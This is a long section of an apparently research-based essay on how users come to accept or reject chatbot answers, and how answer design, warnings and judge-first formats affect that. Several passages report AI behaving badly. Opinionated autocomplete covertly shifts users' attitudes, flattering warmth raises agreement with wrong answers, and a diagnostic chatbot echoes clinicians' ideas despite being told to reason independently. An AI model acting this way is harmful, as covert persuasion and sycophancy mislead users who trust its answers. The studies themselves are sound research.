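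A writing assistant's influence can be even harder to notice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Their posts shifted towards that side, and so did their answers to a later survey.

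Several of the same researchers have since published two further experiments, with 2,582 people in all, in *Science Advances*. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while an AI suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of it, which they could accept by pressing a key. Their attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who never accepted a suggestion.

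Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and this changed their attitudes less than the suggestions did, so learning new arguments doesn't fully explain the effect. The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and recorded participants' attitudes weeks beforehand. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not.

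About three-quarters of the people who received AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others right afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in their views.

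### Why one warning worked and another failed

The wording of the warnings is probably part of the explanation. The warnings that reduced ChatGPT's influence named a political direction and told respondents that it was opposed to their own. The general notice, which said only that AI might be biased, had no detectable effect in the same experiment, though it could have reduced persuasion by up to about a sixth without being detected. DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned these messages at random to people doing the same task, so this comparison is better evidence than comparisons between separate studies.

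Press accounts of the writing study describe its warning differently. Science News likens it to the standard line that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says they told people that the AI was going to be biased and to be careful. None of the accounts mentions a warning that the assistant favoured the participant's political opponents. If the warning named no side, its failure is consistent with that of the general notice.

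The tasks also differed. In the ChatGPT experiment, the chatbot argued against a belief that respondents had just stated, so they could see which claims to resist, and they had three chances to reply. A writing assistant offers endings for the user's sentences without disputing her views. To guard against a slant, she would have to judge each suggestion while composing her own argument.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the writing study, offers three possible mechanisms. People may bring their attitudes into line with what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these mechanisms. In each case, users treat the slanted material as their own thinking, so a warning about the AI gives them no reason to distrust it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside each biased suggestion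 would work, but the study did not test this.

The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. The successful warning removed only 28 per cent of the chatbot's influence. An equally effective warning in the writing study would have reduced a shift of nearly half a point by about 0.13 points. The second writing experiment had 1,097 participants. If they were divided evenly between four groups and their attitudes had a standard deviation of about a point, the standard error of that reduction would be about 0.09, so the experiment could easily have missed it. Williams-Ceci says that the warnings had no effect, so the estimates were presumably close to zero, but an experiment of this size cannot easily distinguish no effect from a modest one.

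Neither study shows whether warnings improve users' judgement. ChatGPT argued only for the economists' view, so in that experiment the successful warning mostly produced mistaken rejections. The warning might have been just as good at stopping people from accepting a false claim. In signal detection terms, it made people more willing to reject claims, but the experiment included no false claims, so it couldn't measure their sensitivity, meaning how well they tell true claims from false ones. A useful experiment would have the chatbot argue for true claims with some people and false ones with others, and give each kind of warning to half of each group. A warning is worth including in a product if it lowers acceptance of false claims more than acceptance of true ones.

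Until someone runs that experiment, designers have little reason to rely on a general disclaimer. It doesn't seem to protect users from slanted answers, though it doesn't seem to harm correct ones either.

### Calling the source an AI or an expert

Changing a source's label is a milder way to alter how people see it than a partisan warning, and in at least one setting the label made no difference. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Boissin and colleagues with 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or another claim that most experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief in a two-round conversation with each participant. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert.

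Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points out of 100, and confidence in the other claims fell by about 6. The drops were similar under both labels, and a more human, conversational tone made no measurable difference. Boissin concludes that the quality of the arguments mattered more than who seemed to be making them.

The labels did not fully convince people, which weakens the comparison, because any real difference between the labels would have shrunk if many people ignored them. Of those whose conversation was labelled as being with an expert, only 45 per cent later described a human, and 21 per cent mentioned that it might have been an AI. But the result fits the other evidence. In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, the label changed how far people followed the advice, but that advice was only a number, with nothing else to judge it by, whereas participants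 in Boissin's study had detailed arguments about their own beliefs.

The labels "AI" and "expert" are also both respectable, and neither implies hostility. A conspiracy believer might distrust experts in general, but the study did not present this one as an opponent. Boissin warns that the result does not rule out source effects elsewhere, and her team plans to test an AI presented as adversarial or untrustworthy. Making a chatbot sound more human is unlikely to get users to accept a correct answer if they think its makers are against them.

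## Writing an answer that users can check

Boissin's experiment suggests that the content of an answer can matter more than who seems to have written it. Designers can add reasons, sources, a confidence score or a second opinion to an answer, or change its tone and framing. Many of these changes make users accept more answers, but a better test of success is whether a change raises acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. If it raises both equally, users are no better at noticing mistakes.

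### When a check is worth the trouble

Verification cost is the time and effort a user needs to check an answer. Suppose someone is about to act on a chatbot's answer, which she thinks has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Acting on a wrong answer would waste 20 minutes of her time. A check that always exposed an error would save her 2 minutes on average (0.1 × 20), so she should check if it takes less than that. In general, a check is worthwhile if

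chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check would reveal it × cost of acting on a wrong answer > verification cost

If she thought the chance of an error was 1 per cent, a check that caught every error would be worth only 12 seconds of her time. If she thought it was 10 per cent, but the page she opened would reveal only half of all errors, the check would be worth a minute.

The more firmly people disbelieve a true answer, the quicker a check has to be to be worth their time, because they see less chance that the answer is right. After hearing the chatbot, the woman who takes vitamin C gave its answer about a 32 per cent chance of being right. If a winter's supply of useless tablets costs her an hour's wages, a conclusive check is worth about 19 minutes of her time. Had she ignored the chatbot and stayed at 5 per cent, it would be worth only 3 minutes. She may also prefer not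 to find out, which would make her less willing to check, although the students in Ditto and Lopez's study examined unwelcome test results more closely than welcome ones.

Real users follow this rule only loosely. Yazan and colleagues found that participants were more likely to open ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, as the rule predicts, and less likely to do so if they trusted chatbots in general. But most participants checked either everything or nothing, which looks more like habit than calculation. Participants who opened more websites were not more likely to answer accurately. The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily have confirmed the mistake.

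*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification however the AI explains itself. It also distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and by the user's strategy. A user who skips a ten-minute check on a trivial question may accept an error and still have made a sensible choice. If many users do this, the designer should make the check quicker before blaming them for carelessness.

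### Explanations and sources

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested these features most directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with a response from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The response included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows the percentage of participants' answers that matched Theta's.

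| What Theta's response included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| **Explanation** | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| **Sources** | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| **Explanation and sources** | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Participants accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the changes between rows are more informative than the levels. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so they pass the test. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5, but the difference between those increases could easily be due to chance. Without sources, participants rated the explanations for wrong and right answers as equally good justifications (5.51 and 5.52, respectively,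 on a seven-point scale).

A chatbot may still do better to give explanations along with its sources. Adding an explanation to the sources gained 6.5 points when the AI's answer was right and lost 8.7 when it was wrong. On two-choice questions, this improves users' overall accuracy as long as the AI is wrong less than about 43 per cent of the time. Theta was wrong more often than that, but only because the study was designed that way. If these rates held for a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, its users would be more accurate with both than with sources alone.

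Participants opened at least one source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants answered 37 per cent of questions correctly if they opened a source and 24 per cent if they didn't. They also spent about a minute longer on the question when they opened one. Part of the difference in accuracy may reflect the kind of person who opens sources. Even after opening a source, participants kept the wrong answer 63 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues had found the sources relevant and generally accurate. When a link goes to a whole page, the reader still has to find the relevant sentence.

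Sources also raised participants' confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation. Irrelevant links would probably have some of the same effect, and users who clicked them would find nothing to correct the error.

A designer can make an answer easier to check by putting the evidence beside it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers looked at eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict, its certainty and boxes they could open to see the two documents it had used. Some also saw a written explanation. The crowdworkers had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

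Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was correct or confident. They used the documents less when they also had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. This is encouraging for users who think a chatbot is biased against them, because they have to take less on trust when it quotes a document.

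This evidence shows what people find useful, not whether they accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Participants also had to assess claims, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question may just want the answer. In an early pilot without a time limit, several participants read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable the sources were, so a chatbot that quotes a document should name the source.

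### Reasons that can expose an error

Some explanations include the information users need to check them. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as 430 million. Participants who noticed the contradiction could check the claim by dividing one figure by the other, without opening a source. Participants still accepted wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent, though this comparison rests on only three questions.

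Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that arguments help much more when readers can follow the reasoning. Conversation helped their participants tell true claims from false ones, and their questions included physics and probability puzzles, where a reader can test each step. Readers can't work out by reasoning how much water skin contains. Fok's theory would predict this difference, although Jones's participants could also question the assistant, while Kim's could not.

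Designers should make sure an answer includes the figures or steps that would look wrong if the answer were wrong. For example, an answer that compares Brazil's population with another country's should give both figures, because "far more people live in Brazil than you might think" gives the reader nothing to compare.

General detail does not have this benefit. One participant in a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues said she would be able to rely on ChatGPT more if it explained more. In the main experiment, when answers had no sources, adding an explanation reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about as much for wrong answers (from 65 to 28 per cent) as for right ones (from 71 to 28 per cent).

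### Stated confidence and tone

A good confidence score would help users decide which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of every 100 answers right. It marks 77 of them as 99 per cent certain and 23 as 60 per cent certain, and both figures are accurate. The first group contains about one error and the second about nine. A user who checks only the 23 doubtful answers will look at about nine of the ten errors for less than a quarter of the effort of checking all 100. If the chatbot marked every answer as 90 per cent certain, its scores would still be accurate on average, but 23 answers chosen at random would typically include only about two errors.

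Current confidence scores may not be good enough for this. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players worked in teams with AI systems. Contest entrants had built the systems from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. In part of each quiz, teams gave their own answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 per cent.

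When humans and AIs disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers was hardly better than chance. The players seem to have realised this, because confidence scores were the main reason for only about 2 per cent of their revised answers. The participants who gave little weight to the invented lie detector's confidence were right for a similar reason. A company that shows answers from more than one model has to put their scores on the same scale, since 93 per cent from one system may mean less than 87 per cent from another.

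An explanation of why the AI is unsure could help users more than a confidence score, because it shows them where to look. Warren and colleagues tested explanations that pointed out where pieces of evidence agreed or conflicted, and expected them to be more useful than explanations of the verdict. But participants found the documents themselves more useful than any explanation.

A friendly tone can influence users, but it has nothing to do with accuracy. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language, while others saw the same content in a neutral style. The researchers stress that warmth roughly doubled the odds of people agreeing with wrong answers. But their estimate for right answers was almost as large, at about 1.9 times, and only just missed statistical significance. Warmth probably made people more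 agreeable in general, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A company may have other reasons to want a friendly chatbot, but it shouldn't expect friendliness to improve users' judgement.

### Showing disagreement

The quiz teams got 43 per cent of answers right on their own and 82 per cent after seeing the AIs' output. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have given 59 per cent. When the AIs disagreed, the players chose correctly 27 per cent of the time early on and 75 per cent later, as they saw which systems scored points. Ordinary users seldom find out so quickly whether an AI was right.

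Agreement between the AIs strongly influenced the teams. They switched to an AI's answer 82 per cent of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but only 45 per cent of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one was correct. Agreement could also mislead teams, which abandoned a correct answer of their own more than 10 per cent of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, compared with 1.7 per cent overall.

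How much a user should trust agreement between AIs depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so an answer they agree on is right about 99 per cent of the time. If half of each chatbot's errors are shared, an agreed answer is right about 94 per cent of the time. If all their errors are shared, it is right 90 per cent of the time, and the second chatbot adds nothing. Several companies' models denied Charlie Kirk's death, so a user who consulted two of them could have become more confident that he was alive.

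Seeing AIs disagree can also lead people to keep a false belief. When a team's answer was wrong and one AI gave the same answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Gor and colleagues report that the overall rate of missing correct AI answers was 3.9 per cent. If the woman who takes vitamin C saw one chatbot deny that it prevents colds and another say that it does, she would probably believe the second. A designer should still let her see real disagreement, and should help her judge between the two answers.

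In the quiz, teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. In one round, a team correctly changed its answer because it trusted one AI's citation more, even though that AI's stated confidence was 80 per cent and the other's was 95 per cent. But players also favoured explanations with quotation marks or wording similar to the question, although coherent reasoning was a better guide to whether the answer was right. Of the most informative features, only grounding in evidence predicted both correctness and what players chose. These are correlations, and systems that cite evidence well may simply be better systems.

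Debate extends this idea by having two AIs argue opposite sides while the user decides who is right. This could make checking easier because each AI has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's case, so the user has to check only that step. This works if a true position is easier to defend than a false one. In a debate on one of the questions where GPT-4.5 never conceded to Jones's participants, users might face two firm, fluent cases and decide based on what they already believed.

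Debate also produces a case for the false side, however poor the evidence. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes a similar problem with Infobot, a chatbot that offered summaries of eight news articles about climate change. Four presented mainstream science and four alternative views, including the claim that climate change is a hoax. In two studies, with 177 and 58 participants, people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted Infobot more than other people did.

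Everyone in these studies used the same chatbot, so the studies cannot show that its balance earned this trust. In the first study, people with strong conspiracy beliefs also spent less time reading the mainstream summaries than the alternative ones. Shreya Dubey, who led the research, warns that presenting the two sides as equals risks legitimising misinformation. Infobot may have gained these users' trust partly by presenting a false claim as respectable. Like neutral prompts, balanced presentation suits questions of value better than questions of fact. On a factual question, an answer can mention a dissenting view and give the evidence for it, so users can see how strong it is.

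### Framing an answer the user won't like

A chatbot can report a fact or tell the user what to do about it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested both styles on 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and decided whether to send medical help or contact the police. Some received advice from a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that the researchers had trained to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, while others received advice from an unbiased version. The advice was either an instruction to call the police or a flag for risk of violence.

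Participants given biased instructions became more likely to call the police on African-American and Muslim men, while those given biased flags showed no detectable difference. The next table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the AI advised it, where 1 means no effect.

| | Unbiased AI | Biased AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians, instruction** | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| **Clinicians, flag** | 1.57 | 0.87 |
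| **Non-experts, instruction** | 2.87 | 3.82 |
| **Non-experts, flag** | 1.18 | 0.99 |

With flags, the good model still had some influence on clinicians and the bad model had none, although the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline statistically significant. Flags from either model had no detectable influence on non-experts. This is also only a rough version of the test, because a biased model is sometimes right. The result suggests that stating a fact and leaving the decision to the user protects people from bad advice, but users without relevant knowledge may make little use of the fact unless the answer explains why it matters.

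One way to explain an answer is to start from what the user cares about. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. For a parent who puts family first and is considering a promotion, one chatbot might recommend refusing it to spend more time with the children. Another might recommend refusing it to stay free for a better job later, and a third might recommend accepting it because the money would help the family. When asked which chatbot they would go to for advice, participants most often chose the third kind (40 per cent), which reasoned from their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it about 8 percentage points more often than the first kind, which matched both their values and the decision.

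So advice can appeal to people even when it contradicts their expected choice. But the researchers inferred that choice from a questionnaire about values, and some participants may have favoured the supposedly opposite decision all along. The dilemmas also had no correct answers. A false answer can appeal to someone's values as easily as a true one, so we should not expect framing an answer around users' values to improve their judgement by itself. This framing should be used to explain why a fact matters to the user, after the evidence has shown that it is true.

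Softer wording seems to achieve little unless it changes what the answer claims. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had a language model rewrite ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. In the first experiment, the model replaced emotive words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism", which had no detectable effect on how much 176 conservatives trusted the headlines. In the second, the model could also change the framing to suit conservative readers. Their trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and liberals' trust rose by 0.16.

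One original headline described a policy as "a license to discriminate", while the reframed version said it was "viewed as permitting discrimination". The reframed claim is weaker, because a reader who thinks the policy is harmless can still believe that other people view it that way. When 88 Republican raters compared the original and reframed headlines, they found in 38 per cent of their judgements that a factual claim had changed, even though the researchers had told the model to preserve the facts. Trust may therefore have risen partly because the new claims were easier to believe. A designer who reframes a factual answer should compare its main claim before and after. For example, "Trials found no reduction in colds" should not become "some researchers question the benefits".

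### One answer written twice

The woman who takes vitamin C asks which brand is best for preventing colds. An accurate chatbot could still answer her badly:

> What a thoughtful question! Vitamin C is one of the world's most popular supplements, and it plays many important roles in the body, including supporting the immune system. However, experts agree that it does not prevent colds. I am 95% confident about this. Some people do find that it works for them, and there are different views on the subject. You should stop taking it and save your money.

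A better answer would be:

> For most people, taking vitamin C every day does not prevent colds, so no brand is better than another for this. A 2013 review by Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials, covered more than 10,000 people from the general population. For every 100 who caught a cold while taking dummy tablets, about 97 caught one while taking vitamin C. People under heavy physical strain, such as marathon runners, caught about half as many colds with vitamin C. Adults who took it daily had colds that were about 8 per cent shorter, which is roughly half a day off a week-long cold. If you want to lose fewer days to illness, that is probably the most you can expect. The review's abstract gives these figures under "Main results".

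The second answer leaves out the compliment because warmth makes people more inclined to agree, whether the answer is right or wrong. It also leaves out the background about the immune system because extra detail can make an answer seem better justified without giving the reader anything to check.

If the chatbot writes "Experts agree", she has to trust its account of what experts think. The new answer names a review and states its result, because most of Kim's participants never opened a source and Warren's participants made heavy use of evidence they could open beside the verdict. It also includes where in the review to find the result, so checking should take only a minute or two. Even if she thought the answer had only a 5 per cent chance of being right, a conclusive check would be worth up to 3 minutes of her time.

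The figures make errors in the answer easier to spot. If it had claimed that vitamin C greatly reduces colds and then given figures of 97 and 100, she could have seen the contradiction herself, as some participants did with the population of Brazil.

The revised answer drops the 95 per cent score because such a number helps only if the chatbot's scores track its accuracy. It gives the limits of the finding instead, so she can see when the main claim might not apply. It also drops the vague remark about different views, which offered her support for a false belief without any evidence, much like the AI that repeated a quiz team's mistake. The result for marathon runners is a real exception, and the answer gives a figure for it.

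The first answer ends with an instruction, whereas the second reports what the tablets can do and leaves the decision to her, following the experiment with flags. The second also relates the result to her wish to be ill less often, as Park's most popular chatbot might have done. Its main claim is as blunt as in the first answer, because softening it would have made the answer less true.

Each change has some support, but the experiments tested them separately and on other topics. A designer should test the whole format with false answers as well as true ones. For example, some people could see this answer and others an equally clear one claiming that vitamin C prevents colds, with invented figures and the same reference to the review. The format passes if, compared with the old one, it raises acceptance of the true answer more than acceptance of the false one. The test needs human readers.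 When Feroz and Kunst had six language models simulate their participants, all six predicted that replacing emotive words would raise conservatives' trust, but it did not.

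## Choosing when to show the answer

A designer who has written a clear answer still has to decide when users should see it. Chatbots normally show their answers at once. There are three main alternatives:

- **After the user answers:** the user records an answer, then sees the AI's and can change her mind.
- **On request:** the user sees the AI's answer only if she asks for it.
- **On disagreement:** the user records an answer and sees the AI's only if it is different.

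All three designs give users a chance to think before the AI can influence them, which should help them notice its mistakes. But users who have already made up their minds may be slower to accept a correct answer. These designs suit tasks where users can form their own judgement, such as marking an essay or reading an X-ray. They are less suited to factual questions, such as the population of a town, because the user usually has no answer to record.

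### Cognitive forcing

The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors think again before they settle on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this approach, known in medicine as cognitive forcing, to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some designs showed its suggestion at once, while others required participants to answer first, ask for the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

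When the AI was wrong, participants identified the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, 27 per cent with cognitive forcing and 49 per cent without AI. Forcing recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, however, accuracy was 56 per cent with immediate suggestions, 57 per cent with forcing and 42 per cent without AI. This implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right, which almost cancelled out the gain when it was wrong. The main results pool the three forcing designs, so they don't show how well each one worked.

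Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people resisted wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Part of this link may have little to do with design, because people who trust an AI more are also more likely to follow its mistakes. People with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy demanding thought, gained the most from forcing. They were also the ones who liked it less than seeing the suggestion at once.

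### The trainee-teacher experiment

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, analysed results from 218 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's.

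One scenario described a student who rarely volunteered to speak in class but took notes and completed tasks. The AI's misleading recommendation treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading in this way, and the other half matched the experts' choices. One group saw the recommendations before answering, another answered first and could then revise, and a third group had no AI. The table gives percentages for the two groups with AI.

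| | Recommendation first | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers, good recommendation** | 66.2 | 65.2 |
| **Right answers, misleading recommendation** | 37.3 | 53.5 |
| **Copied the misleading recommendation in full** | 46.8 | 25.8 |
| **Right answers overall** | 51.8 | 59.4 |

Judging before seeing the AI's recommendation raised accuracy by 16 points when the recommendation was misleading. Yan's odds ratios imply that trainees without AI were right about half the time, so misleading recommendations did little harm to those who judged first.

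The harm from judging first is less certain. When the recommendation was good, judging first lowered performance by only 1 point in the raw figures, but by about 4 points in the main statistical model, which adjusts for how well each trainee did on earlier questions without AI. The margin of error runs from a small gain to a loss of more than 10 points. The overall improvement of nearly 8 points also depends on the AI being wrong half the time, and would be smaller with a more accurate AI.

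### The face-matching experiments

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used a much more accurate AI in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from software that judged 92.5 per cent of the pairs correctly.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the software's verdict at once for half of the pairs and could request it for the others. They requested it for 26.5 per cent of those pairs, probably when they were unsure, and were more likely to follow it than a verdict that appeared automatically. When they did not ask, they avoided some of the software's mistakes but made more of their own. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. Participants in the "I don't know" experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues asked more often, consulting the AI on most questions.

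In another experiment, participants always saw the verdict and could request a score for how similar the faces were. Those who requested the score agreed with the verdict less often, and did worse when the verdict was right. Users may ask for an answer because they are unsure, but ask for more information about it because they already doubt it.

In the last experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first and saw the software's verdict only if it contradicted them. They kept their answer 84 per cent of the time when they were right and the software was wrong, and 41 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the software was right. Those who switched to the right answer were no more confident than people who ended up wrong. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people who have formed their own judgement view contradictory advice with considerable scepticism.

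But the 41 per cent figure covers only pairs that participants had already got wrong on their own, which were probably harder than average, and there is no matching figure for people who saw the verdict at once. So the 41 per cent doesn't show that judging first made people more sceptical. For a fairer comparison, the next table includes every pair and converts the reported percentages into errors per 1,000 pairs.

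| | Verdict at once | Verdict on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Rejected a right verdict** | 56 | 40 |
| **Accepted a wrong verdict** | 21 | 9 |
| **Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no verdict** | – | 19 |
| **All errors** | 77 | 68 |

People rejected fewer correct verdicts when they judged first. They also shared more of the software's mistakes (28 compared with 21), because nothing alerted them when they and the software were both wrong. Overall accuracy was 93.2 per cent when people saw the software's verdict only if it disagreed with theirs, and 92.3 per cent when they saw it immediately, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' first answers alone were right about 88 per cent of the time.

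In the disagreement design, people saw the verdict for only about 15 per cent of pairs, and seeing it may have prompted them to look at the faces again. No group judged first and then always saw the verdict, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of judging first from the effect of being prompted to look again.

### A comparison or a commitment

Judging before seeing the AI's answer could protect a user from wrong advice in two ways. It gives her an independent answer to compare with the AI's, which makes disagreements easier to notice. It also gives her a position to defend. Defending a position should make her reject more correct advice too, but comparing answers need not.

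Yan says that the trainee-teacher experiment cannot isolate one mechanism. The two procedures also differed in other ways. For example, only the recommendation-first group was prompted to reread the scenario. But the results make it unlikely that commitment alone was responsible. If judging first had simply made every trainee stick to her first answer, accuracy would have been about 50 per cent with both good and misleading recommendations. That would explain most of the improvement on misleading recommendations, but accuracy with good ones would have fallen from 66 to about 50 per cent, and it fell only to 65.

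The results would also fit a more selective kind of commitment, in which trainees may have defended only the answers they felt sure of, which were probably right more often than the rest. The researchers could test this by showing some participants another trainee's answer instead of asking for their own. These participants would have something to compare with the AI's recommendation but no position to defend. If they caught as many mistakes as people who had judged first, comparison would be a better explanation than commitment.

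The difference matters for unwelcome answers, which none of these experiments tested. The woman who takes vitamin C made up her mind years ago, so if a chatbot asked for her opinion before replying, it would give her nothing new to compare with its answer and might make it harder for her to change her mind.

### When judging first pays

Judging first is worthwhile if

e × gain × cost of accepting a wrong answer > (1 − e) × loss × cost of rejecting a right answer + cost of the extra time

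Here e is the AI's error rate. The gain is how much judging first raises users' accuracy when the AI is wrong, and the loss is how much it lowers their accuracy when the AI is right. If mistakes are equally harmful in both cases and judging first takes no extra time, this gives a break-even error rate like the one for scepticism in general.

Asking users to judge before they see the AI's answer helps less when they know little about the subject, because they will often be wrong even if they resist the AI. Users' accuracy matters even more if judging first only makes them stick to their own answers. In that case, if wrongly rejecting the AI's answer is as harmful as wrongly accepting it, judging first helps only when users are more accurate than the AI. When the AI is more accurate, judging first must also help users recognise which of their own answers to keep.

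Judging first would probably help a trainee teacher whose AI is wrong in 30 per cent of classroom cases. With a gain of 16 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of 4 when it is right, judging first would prevent about five mistakes in every 100 decisions and cause about three. That is a net benefit even if both kinds of mistake are equally serious, provided that the extra time matters little. The break-even point is an AI error rate of about 20 per cent, and the meals experiment gives a similar figure. If the loss were only 1 point, as in the raw data, the break-even rate would be about 6 per cent.

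Withholding the answer until users have made their own judgement would probably not be worthwhile for the experts in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). In this experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from software that was 94 per cent accurate. Eight recorded their diagnoses before seeing the software's, and eleven saw the software's diagnoses from the start. Those who judged first revised only 5 per cent of the diagnoses that conflicted with the software's, although the accuracy figures suggest that the software was right in about two-thirds of the conflicts. Overall, they were 90 per cent accurate, compared with 91 per cent for the other group.

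For the findings on which experts were most likely to agree, when the software was wrong, accuracy was 66 per cent if radiologists judged first and 62 per cent if they did not. When the software was right, accuracy was 94 per cent if they judged first and 96 per cent if they did not. If the software were wrong on 6 per cent of these findings, judging first would prevent about two mistakes per 1,000 findings and cause about 19. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong finding did at least eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These differences are only rough estimates because the study had so few radiologists.

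Radiologists who made a judgement before seeing the software's answer did not take detectably longer, but they rated the software as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that a second opinion may not influence experts who have already formed a judgement.

Showing the AI's answer only when it differs from the user's may work better if the AI is accurate. In the face-matching experiment, this raised accuracy by about 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 9 when it was wrong. On those figures, it improves accuracy overall when the AI is wrong less than about 15 per cent of the time. In the trainee-teacher result, by contrast, judging first helped most when the AI was often wrong.

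Chatbots create another difficulty because they may read the user's answer before giving their own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a chatbot with 70 clinicians, some of whom saw its diagnosis before making their own and some afterwards. A summary of the trial gives the clinicians' accuracy as 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources.

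When the AI went second, it often repeated the clinician's ideas, even though the researchers had instructed it to reason independently. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's in 48 per cent of sampled cases when the AI went second and in 3 per cent when it went first. A clinician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A designer who asks users to judge first should therefore generate the AI's answer without giving the model the user's answer.

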